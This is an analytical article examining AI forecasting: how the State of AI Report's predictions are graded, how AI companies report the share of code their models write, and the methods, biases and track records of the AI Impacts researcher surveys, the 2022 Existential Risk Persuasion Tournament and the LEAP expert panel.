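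A grader's own investments are another reason for outside grading. The second hit from 2025 was the prediction that a major AI laboratory would return to releasing open models to win over the US administration. The State of AI Report's first piece of evidence is a release by Poolside, and Air Street Capital was Poolside's first investor. The report also cites the chipmaker NVIDIA, so the grade doesn't depend on Poolside alone, but none of the releases shows the companies' motives.

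Choosing the questions matters as much as grading them, because anyone can score well by predicting near-certain events such as the sunrise. The report's authors say a coin flip is the wrong comparison for their predictions, since most concern rare events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. They say that predicting "nothing unusual" would score well without telling readers anything.

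The list of predictions largely supports them. Only about four of the 69 were predictions that things would stay roughly as they were, for example that NVIDIA's challengers would fail to dent its market position. Three of those were hits and one was a partial hit. Without those four, the strict hit rate would still be 46%.

Outside opinion also supports their case. When the 2025 predictions came out, *The Year AI Went Industrial* said that most of them seemed like "matters of course". Its three examples were AI agents making over 5% of a large retailer's online sales, an AI-made film attracting a large audience, and resistance to data centers swaying elections. The first prediction turned out to be wrong, and the other two were partly right.

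Still, "rare" can mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and a 48% hit rate would be extraordinary for events with a 5% chance but unremarkable for those with a 40% chance. To show which kind they had predicted, the authors would have to publish their own probabilities in advance or compare their record with other people's forecasts on the same questions.

### How much of their own code AI companies say AI writes

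Much of what Benaich reports about the leading laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. People now often cite the laboratories' figures on their own use of AI as evidence of how fast the field is moving. In October 2024, for example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

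Anthropic's paper *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The Next Web used the 80% figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), but The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

Google's figure of a quarter and Anthropic's 80% come from different companies, which may count AI-written code differently. One could count lines and the other whole changes, and they could differ in how they treat code that a person has edited. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show how far AI coding advanced in the time between them.

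Even an accurate share is a poor measure of productivity. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines of code a week. If it still produces 1,000 lines but AI now writes 800 of them, the AI share is 80%. If people still write 1,000 lines and AI adds 4,000, the share is also 80%, but the team produces five times as much code. Producing more code also doesn't necessarily mean doing more useful work.

Anthropic reports that human review of code has become its new bottleneck, and refers to Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does:

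overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of total time the part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If writing code took 40% of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6 times. Even if writing code took no time, the overall speedup would be about 1.7 times unless reviewing, planning and testing also became faster.

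### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure more directly how much of the work of developing AI is done by AI. Benaich's figure of 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February, comes from this index. People supervised even the work that Claude led.

Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. This may be the only practical way to classify so much material, but a model could give similar models too much credit. If Claude actually led 10% of the work in August, and the rater identified all of that correctly but also credited Claude with 18% of the rest, the index would show about 26%.

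The low figure for February is some evidence against an error of that size. If the same model had rated similar work in February and made the same kind of mistake, the figure could not have been below 1%. This argument is weaker if the rater changed between the two months. It is also weaker if the kind of work changed, because it is harder to say who led a project when people and AI contribute to every step.

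To check the index, an outsider would need the rating instructions, a record of which version of the model applied them each month, and a random sample of the work for people to rate independently. Knowing how much of Anthropic's research the index leaves out would also help, since the 26% is a share of only the part it measures.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can measure some effects of these systems. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. Anyone with enough computing resources can count the public commits that carry the tool's label. This count leaves out commits in private projects and commits from which users have removed the label, and it doesn't measure the quality of the code.

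Public benchmarks are another check. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. But the benchmark doesn't test the much harder task of deciding which study to do.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. This is largely right, because only the companies know how their unreleased models perform, how researchers divide their time, how much computing power each project uses and how often someone has to redo an AI system's work. They also decide which of these figures to publish. A high figure for automation can help Anthropic sell Claude and supports its call for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI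 development worldwide. This gives the company two reasons to publish such a figure, though it doesn't make the figure false.

Companies can let outsiders examine some of this evidence privately. METR reviewed the section on the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier METR research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. The reviewers also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. An outside review can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning, but readers still have to trust the reviewers about anything confidential.

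Anthropic's *Economic Research*, which covers how customers use Claude, comes with data that outsiders can reanalyze, including breakdowns by country and region. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) combines a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies with usage records from OpenAI's business customers. Automated systems classified the customers' messages, and OpenAI says none of its employees read individual customers' data. This protects customers' privacy, but the published results depend on classifications that outsiders can't check against the original messages.

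## AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed AI researchers four times. They write to every author they can reach from certain conferences, whereas Benaich's team issued an open call. They have barely changed the questions since 2016, so readers can compare the answers over time. The press mostly quotes the year by which the combined answers give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The table also gives the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL).

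| Answers collected | Where the authors had published | Invited | Answered | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | Two conferences | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Five conferences and a journal | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 used) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

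The sample and response rate for the 2016 survey come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). That survey covered researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the next two surveys, from 2022 and 2023. It doesn't give the number of invitations for 2022, but 738 responses at a response rate of 17% imply about 4,300 invitations. The 2023 survey added researchers who had published at the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR.

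Portfolio supplies the figures for the fourth survey. The team excluded 472 of the 2,052 respondents, nearly a quarter, because it had invited them by mistake. Portfolio also gives the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI as 2059 instead of 2060, a negligible difference.

The HLMI date has moved by 19 years since 2016, and 13 of those years came in the 14 months between the second and third surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The new venues don't seem to explain the change, since the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the whole sample. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents who answered in one of the survey's two formats, and found it very unlikely to be due to chance.

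Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions. Respondents gave earlier dates than in the 2022 survey for 21 of them and later dates for 11, with an average shift of one year. Most of these tasks were expected in less than ten years, so their dates could not move much earlier. But 18 of the tasks had also appeared in the 2016 survey, and respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of those than the 2016 group had, even though they gave an earlier date for HLMI.

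### The 21-month delay

The fourth survey's results came out 21 months after researchers answered it. The third survey closed on 24 October 2023, and a preprint of its results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was online by 5 January, less than three months later.

In July 2025, Grace wrote that the new results "should be out soon", replying to the forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). Three months later, she again said they were coming in AI Impacts' FAQ, where she also defended releasing the 2023 results before peer review, arguing that AI survey results are "much more interesting sooner than later".

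The delay meant that other researchers kept using old figures. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gave 2047 as the researchers' date for HLMI, although the newer group's answers, given 16 months earlier, put it at 2042. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study of an audience at Harvard, used the 2023 median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster as its benchmark. The median answer to that question in the unpublished survey was already 10%.

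The 2042 date is also two years old, because respondents gave it in 2024 and the results came out in 2026. The previous date moved by five years in 14 months, so there is no good reason to assume that researchers would still say 2042 in December 2026.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats and randomly assigns each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that HLMI will arrive within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Either way, each respondent provides three pairs of a year and a probability.

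The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a curve that starts at zero and rises toward 100%, with one number controlling its shape and another its time scale. Two numbers usually can't match three answers exactly, so the analysts use the curve that comes closest. Finally, they average all the curves:

average chance by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

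F₁(t) is the probability the first person gives for HLMI by year t, and n is the number of people. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. The 2023 HLMI average combined 1,714 people's curves.

Suppose three invented respondents answer in 2023 in the fixed-probabilities format. Their answers lie almost exactly on gamma curves of the same shape, for which the chance of HLMI within t years is 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x), where x = 1.678 × t ÷ m and m is the number of years until the respondent's 50% date.

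| | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% | Chance by 2033 | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2046 | Chance by 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 / 10 / 23 | 50% | 85% | 90% | 100% |
| Ben | 6 / 20 / 46 | 21% | 50% | 57% | 92% |
| Chen | 48 / 150 / 348 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| Average | | 24% | 46% | 50% | 68% |

AI Impacts' method gives 2046, a date nobody in the group named. The median of the three 50% dates is Ben's, 2043, and their average is 60 years, or 2083.

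Averaging the dates is a poor choice because one extreme answer can dominate the result. If Chen's 50% date were 1,500 years away instead of 150, the average of the dates would jump to 2533. AI Impacts' date would move by less than a year, because Chen's chance of HLMI in the 2040s was already close to zero. But adding a second respondent with Chen's original answers would move AI Impacts' date from 2046 to about 2064. The number of skeptics therefore affects AI Impacts' method much more than how extreme they are, so its result depends on who answers the survey.

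The average also spreads the probability very widely. Ana is 90% sure of HLMI by 2046 and Ben by 2069, but the average doesn't reach 90% until about 2241. Its late dates mostly reflect disagreement between people rather than any one person's uncertainty. The method also can't properly represent someone who thinks HLMI may never happen, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%.

The choice of curve matters most for dates beyond those respondents considered. In the fixed-years format, Chen would have answered about 1%, 2% and 11% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A curve that assumes the same chance of arrival every year would come within three percentage points of each answer, but it would put Chen's 50% date almost 300 years away instead of 150. The choice of curve has little effect on a group date in the 2040s. But the FAOL date in the 2023 survey was 93 years away, and half of the respondents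 had usually given probabilities for no more than 50 years ahead, so their probabilities for later years came from the fitted curves.

In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with code that anyone can use to try other methods on the data.

The two formats also produce very different answers. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 2040 among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format and 2057 among those given the fixed-years format. The combined date, 2047, is a compromise between the two groups. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the change in the combined date since 2022. That change is probably real, because both surveys combined the two formats, and even 2057 is earlier than the combined date from 2022.

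### HLMI and full automation of labor

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger. The forecast date for FAOL was later than the date for HLMI by 75 years in the first survey, 104 in the second, 69 in the third and 56 in the fourth. These gaps are inconsistent with the definitions. HLMI covers every task, and the occupations that FAOL covers consist of tasks, so FAOL should arrive by the time HLMI does, or very soon after.

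The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected society to have machines that could do everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". That would not explain their answers, because under the survey's definitions a world that had such machines but refused to use them would still have reached full automation of labor.

Besides the wording, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may see tasks and occupations as less connected than the definitions imply. They also point to two differences in how AI Impacts presented the questions.

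The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but the FAOL question didn't, so people answering about FAOL could allow for wars or disasters that might stop progress. This can't easily explain the whole gap between the forecasts, because respondents gave FAOL a lower chance even in the near term. The combined answers in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so its chance by 2037 was probably around 30%. The chance of FAOL by 2037 was only 10%. For disruption alone to reduce 30% to 10%, respondents would have had to believe there was about a two in three chance that some disaster would stop AI progress within 14 years. It seems unlikely that so many AI researchers were that pessimistic.

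The other difference was that respondents answered questions about particular occupations before estimating FAOL. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and give a date for that too. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. This seems the more promising explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by leaving out the earlier questions for a random half of respondents.

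If this is the cause, it isn't clear which date is better. Thinking about hard cases could make people more realistic, or it could make them focus too much on one job that is hard to automate.

Other answers in the 2023 survey fit the HLMI date better than the FAOL date. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. That is a stronger condition than FAOL, yet the FAOL date was 69 years after the HLMI date. AI Impacts also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If each area kept progressing at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than the 93 for FAOL.

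AI Impacts put the two main questions to different random groups, so the gap doesn't prove that any respondent gave contradictory answers. Because the groups were random, they should have held similar views, which makes the gap hard to explain by anything except the questions. A journalist who reports only 2042 leaves out the 2098 date from the same survey for nearly the same event, so it is best to quote both.

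### Estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts asked about the risk of human extinction in four ways in 2023. In one question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three questions about AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

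| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third result is odd because its median is twice as high as the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two.

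The shares in the last column explain most of this. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few more people choose the higher figure. Here, the share answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, just past half. The two groups' opinions differed much less than their medians did.

This also affects the most striking change in the fourth survey. On the general question about AI advances, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. For the three extinction questions combined, Portfolio reports that 51% of the 2024 respondents answered 10% or more. Combining the 2023 answers in the same way gives about 46.5%. It would therefore be misleading to say that researchers' estimate of the risk doubled, because the share who answered 10% or more rose by only four or five percentage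 points.

The mean is higher than the median because some respondents think disaster is quite likely. In 2024, 26% put the risk at 25% or more. The mean also depends on how the question is asked. In 2023, it was 9% when respondents divided their probability among five outcomes, but 16.2% when they answered the general extinction question by itself.

Researchers who worry about a disaster are often optimistic overall. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. On a separate question, 55% said public concern about AI risk was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

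Respondents were divided on the pace of AI progress. In 2024, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said slower progress and 29% said the current speed. They agreed more about AI safety research, which 72% wanted society to give higher priority in 2024, up from 49% in 2016.

Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' FAQ that it isn't clear which disasters respondents have in mind. Some wrote in risks other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Other worries were also much more common than extinction. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

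Portfolio cites a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Both this result and the numerical risk estimates can be right, because someone can give disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about other things.

Another criticism is that people who say 5% may mean a much smaller probability. Karger and colleagues (2023) found that college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. Grace replies that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave much higher figures, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. Her argument is plausible, but AI Impacts could test it by showing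 some of its own respondents the same examples.

### Researchers who didn't answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey didn't take it. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the results, a reader named lilly objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American also warned that the survey might be biased toward an "alarmist perspective".

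In the Harvard study, researchers put nearly the same extinction question to people who had come to a public event about AI risk. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the average in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The researchers think the difference is partly due to self-selection, and partly to the later date, small changes in wording and the use of answer ranges instead of exact numbers.

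AI Impacts tries to prevent this kind of selection. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and Grace's team paid respondents and sent many reminders. In 2022, she also tried invitations with different institutions' names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The logos made little difference to the response rate, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

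In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace calculates that the median estimate of extinction risk would still have been 5% if everyone who quit or skipped the question had been among the least worried. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction first came up on the third page, so many of them probably left before seeing it.

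Grace concludes that it is "highly implausible" that committed AI safety researchers produced the 5% figure. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents had thought about the topic "a great deal", which limits how many could be committed AI safety researchers.

This is a good answer to the charge that activists swamped the survey, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at least a 5% chance. If people with that opinion were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about half of the researchers AI Impacts contacted:

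(58 ÷ 1.4) ÷ (58 ÷ 1.4 + 42) = 50%

With an overall response rate of 15%, this would require response rates of only about 17.5% in the more worried group and 12.5% among the rest. Response rates could differ by that much even if the worried researchers weren't activists. With a slightly larger difference, the true median would fall below 5%. But the more important finding would hold even if the worried group were twice as likely to respond, because about 41% of the researchers would still give a disaster at least a 5% chance.

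In 2023, AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many of the people who hadn't responded. The differences it could measure may have skewed the results in more than one direction. Women were only about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk, so a fuller response from them would have made the results more alarming.

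*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang and colleagues, reports a similar 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Men made up 91% of the respondents and 89% of the non-respondents. According to Grace and colleagues, about 20% of those surveyed responded, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in each of AI Impacts' first three surveys. AI Impacts' response rates were similar, so a low rate by itself doesn't seem to produce a high estimate of risk. But the lower figure also shows that two surveys of much the same population can disagree.

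The response rate has fallen with every AI Impacts survey. Grace argues that the 2023 survey's 15% was normal for such a large survey, and cites an analysis in which the expected response rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. The fourth survey's 10% may therefore be normal, but respondents can be unrepresentative even when the response rate is normal. Grace's detailed replies concern the 2023 respondents, so they can't show that the smaller share who answered in 2024 was equally representative.

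In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined to take its survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One worried that the survey would help campaigns to slow AI, and the other that it would draw attention away from more immediate problems. Twelve responses can't show how common this is, but they confirm that some researchers decline because of their opinions.

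### Conference authors as forecasters

The choice of conferences probably also leaves researchers at the leading AI companies underrepresented. These researchers can see unreleased models, so the survey may be missing some of the best-informed people. They may also be more optimistic than others about their employers' technology. Including more of them would probably make the forecast HLMI date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

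Even full access to the newest models wouldn't make someone a good forecaster. Grace and colleagues note that experts in other subjects have often predicted poorly. They add that their respondents disagree so widely that many must be far from the truth.

Disagreement alone wouldn't make the combined forecast useless, because the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate if the errors cancel out. But differences caused by question wording don't cancel. If the fixed-years format pushes nearly everyone's date later, surveying another 10,000 people would only measure the same distorted answer more precisely. Similarly, the 2023 survey had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one because more people took part, which made the average less affected by chance, although they agreed with one another no more than before.

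Forecasting skill may also affect people's conclusions about risk. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The superforecasters had better general forecasting records, but the AI experts knew more about the technology, and neither group had a record on questions like this one. Some of the shorter-range forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys can now be checked, which provides a better test of the researchers' judgment.

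Grace's defense of the surveys would hold even if the dates were wrong. She argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that even rough guesses can disprove this. Governments also have to act on some view of the future, and she would rather they used the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Her arguments are a reasonable case for asking researchers what they think, but they give little support for planning around 2042 in particular.

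Grace and colleagues have published the full set of questions and the anonymized answers, so critics who suspect that AI Impacts' funders influenced the results can check much of the work themselves. They can, for example, recalculate the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with a different averaging rule, or exclude everyone with a strong interest in AI risk. However, reanalysis can't recover the opinions of people who didn't respond to the survey.

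## How expert forecasts have compared with events

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Nobody can yet check their dates for high-level machine intelligence. In the surveys that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if none chooses to. A public demonstration is therefore enough to show that a task is feasible, but it is harder to show that a task isn't, because a laboratory might have succeeded if it had tried.

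The table lists six tasks from the 2016 survey. The second column gives the approximate year by which respondents estimated a 50% chance of success.

| Task | 2016 forecast | What happened | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in July 2019 | Pluribus never entered the tournament |
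| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in October 2019 | AlphaStar didn't play from video of the screen, as the question required, and the best players could still beat it |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | No robot had done it by 2022 | A rich laboratory might have managed it within a year |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | Codex made frequent mistakes |
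| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam with essays in March 2023 | The essay also had to get past plagiarism detectors |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | The Olympiad is a different contest, for school students |

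Four of the five tasks with a forecast date of 2026 or earlier were achieved early, poker by some months and the others by about three years. The fifth, laundry, was not achieved by its forecast date. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late if the Olympiad result is a fair substitute, though the 2023 respondents had already brought that date forward by more than a decade. These six tasks aren't a random sample. The Putnam is included only because progress was fast, and a 2016 forecast for 2050 can't be shown to have been too optimistic until that date has passed.

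Software tasks came sooner than expected and the physical task came later, and survey forecasts for occupations have followed the same pattern. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 group for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

The shift to later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016 seems to suggest that the first group was too optimistic, but part of it may come from the method. AI Impacts kept the 2016 tasks on its list even if they had already been done, and the curve fitted to each person's answers starts at zero in the year of the survey, so it can't produce a date in the past. A respondent in 2023 who knew about Pluribus could not give a date for poker earlier than 2023.

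Among the newer tasks, the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance to each of two abilities by 2028: fine-tuning a language model (adjusting an existing model with further training) without human help, and building a payment processing website from scratch. Coding agents can probably do the first already. Whether they can do the second is more arguable, because a demonstration site that accepts test payments is much less reliable than one a bank would trust.

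### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a clearer test because its questions had fixed dates and the organizers scored the answers. It ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and produced the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of extinction risk mentioned earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes.

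Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the results on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
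| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes depended heavily on progress in large language models. Anyone who underestimated that progress in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

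The experts' forecasts about AI were closer than the superforecasters', though perhaps only because specialists expect more of the technology they study. On climate technology, the same optimism made experts less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

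The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

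Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the questions favored these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

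Extending a trend line is therefore a serious alternative to asking experts, at least for forecasts up to two or three years ahead. But the comparison pools all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the four AI results.

### LEAP and its forecast for general AI

In June 2025, the institute launched a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. The institute sought prominent people whom policymakers were likely to consult, whereas AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has published at certain conferences. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2%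 of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Open Philanthropy, which has also funded AI Impacts and Metaculus, is one of LEAP's two named funders.

The institute sends out a new set of questions roughly every month and had completed nine of these waves by June 2026. In the first three, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and often wrote out their reasons. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, or 82% of the panel. That rate isn't comparable with AI Impacts' response rates of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, because LEAP's experts had already agreed to join.

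For many questions, panelists give a median forecast and low and high forecasts. Murphy and colleagues use these to attribute 49% of the total variation to each person's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between people. The disagreement can be very wide. When the panel estimated what share of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, the top quarter of experts said at least half and the bottom quarter said less than 10%.

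Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system on sale to customers that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

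The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The dates assume that the event happens this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is lower:

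chance by 2050 = 80% × 50% = 40%

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must be 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other.

### LEAP's first results

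Two short-range LEAP forecasts already look too low. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets.

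A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a small number of solved problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. If the 15 problems are a random sample of similar ones, five successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts very probably underestimated the models, but the score is too imprecise to show by how much.

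The second forecast used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, which was above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

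The experts' figure implies a horizon that doubles about every seven months. METR's published record doubled in under three weeks because METR added one model to its chart, not because AI improved that much in that time. A fair comparison would use the record at the end of the year.

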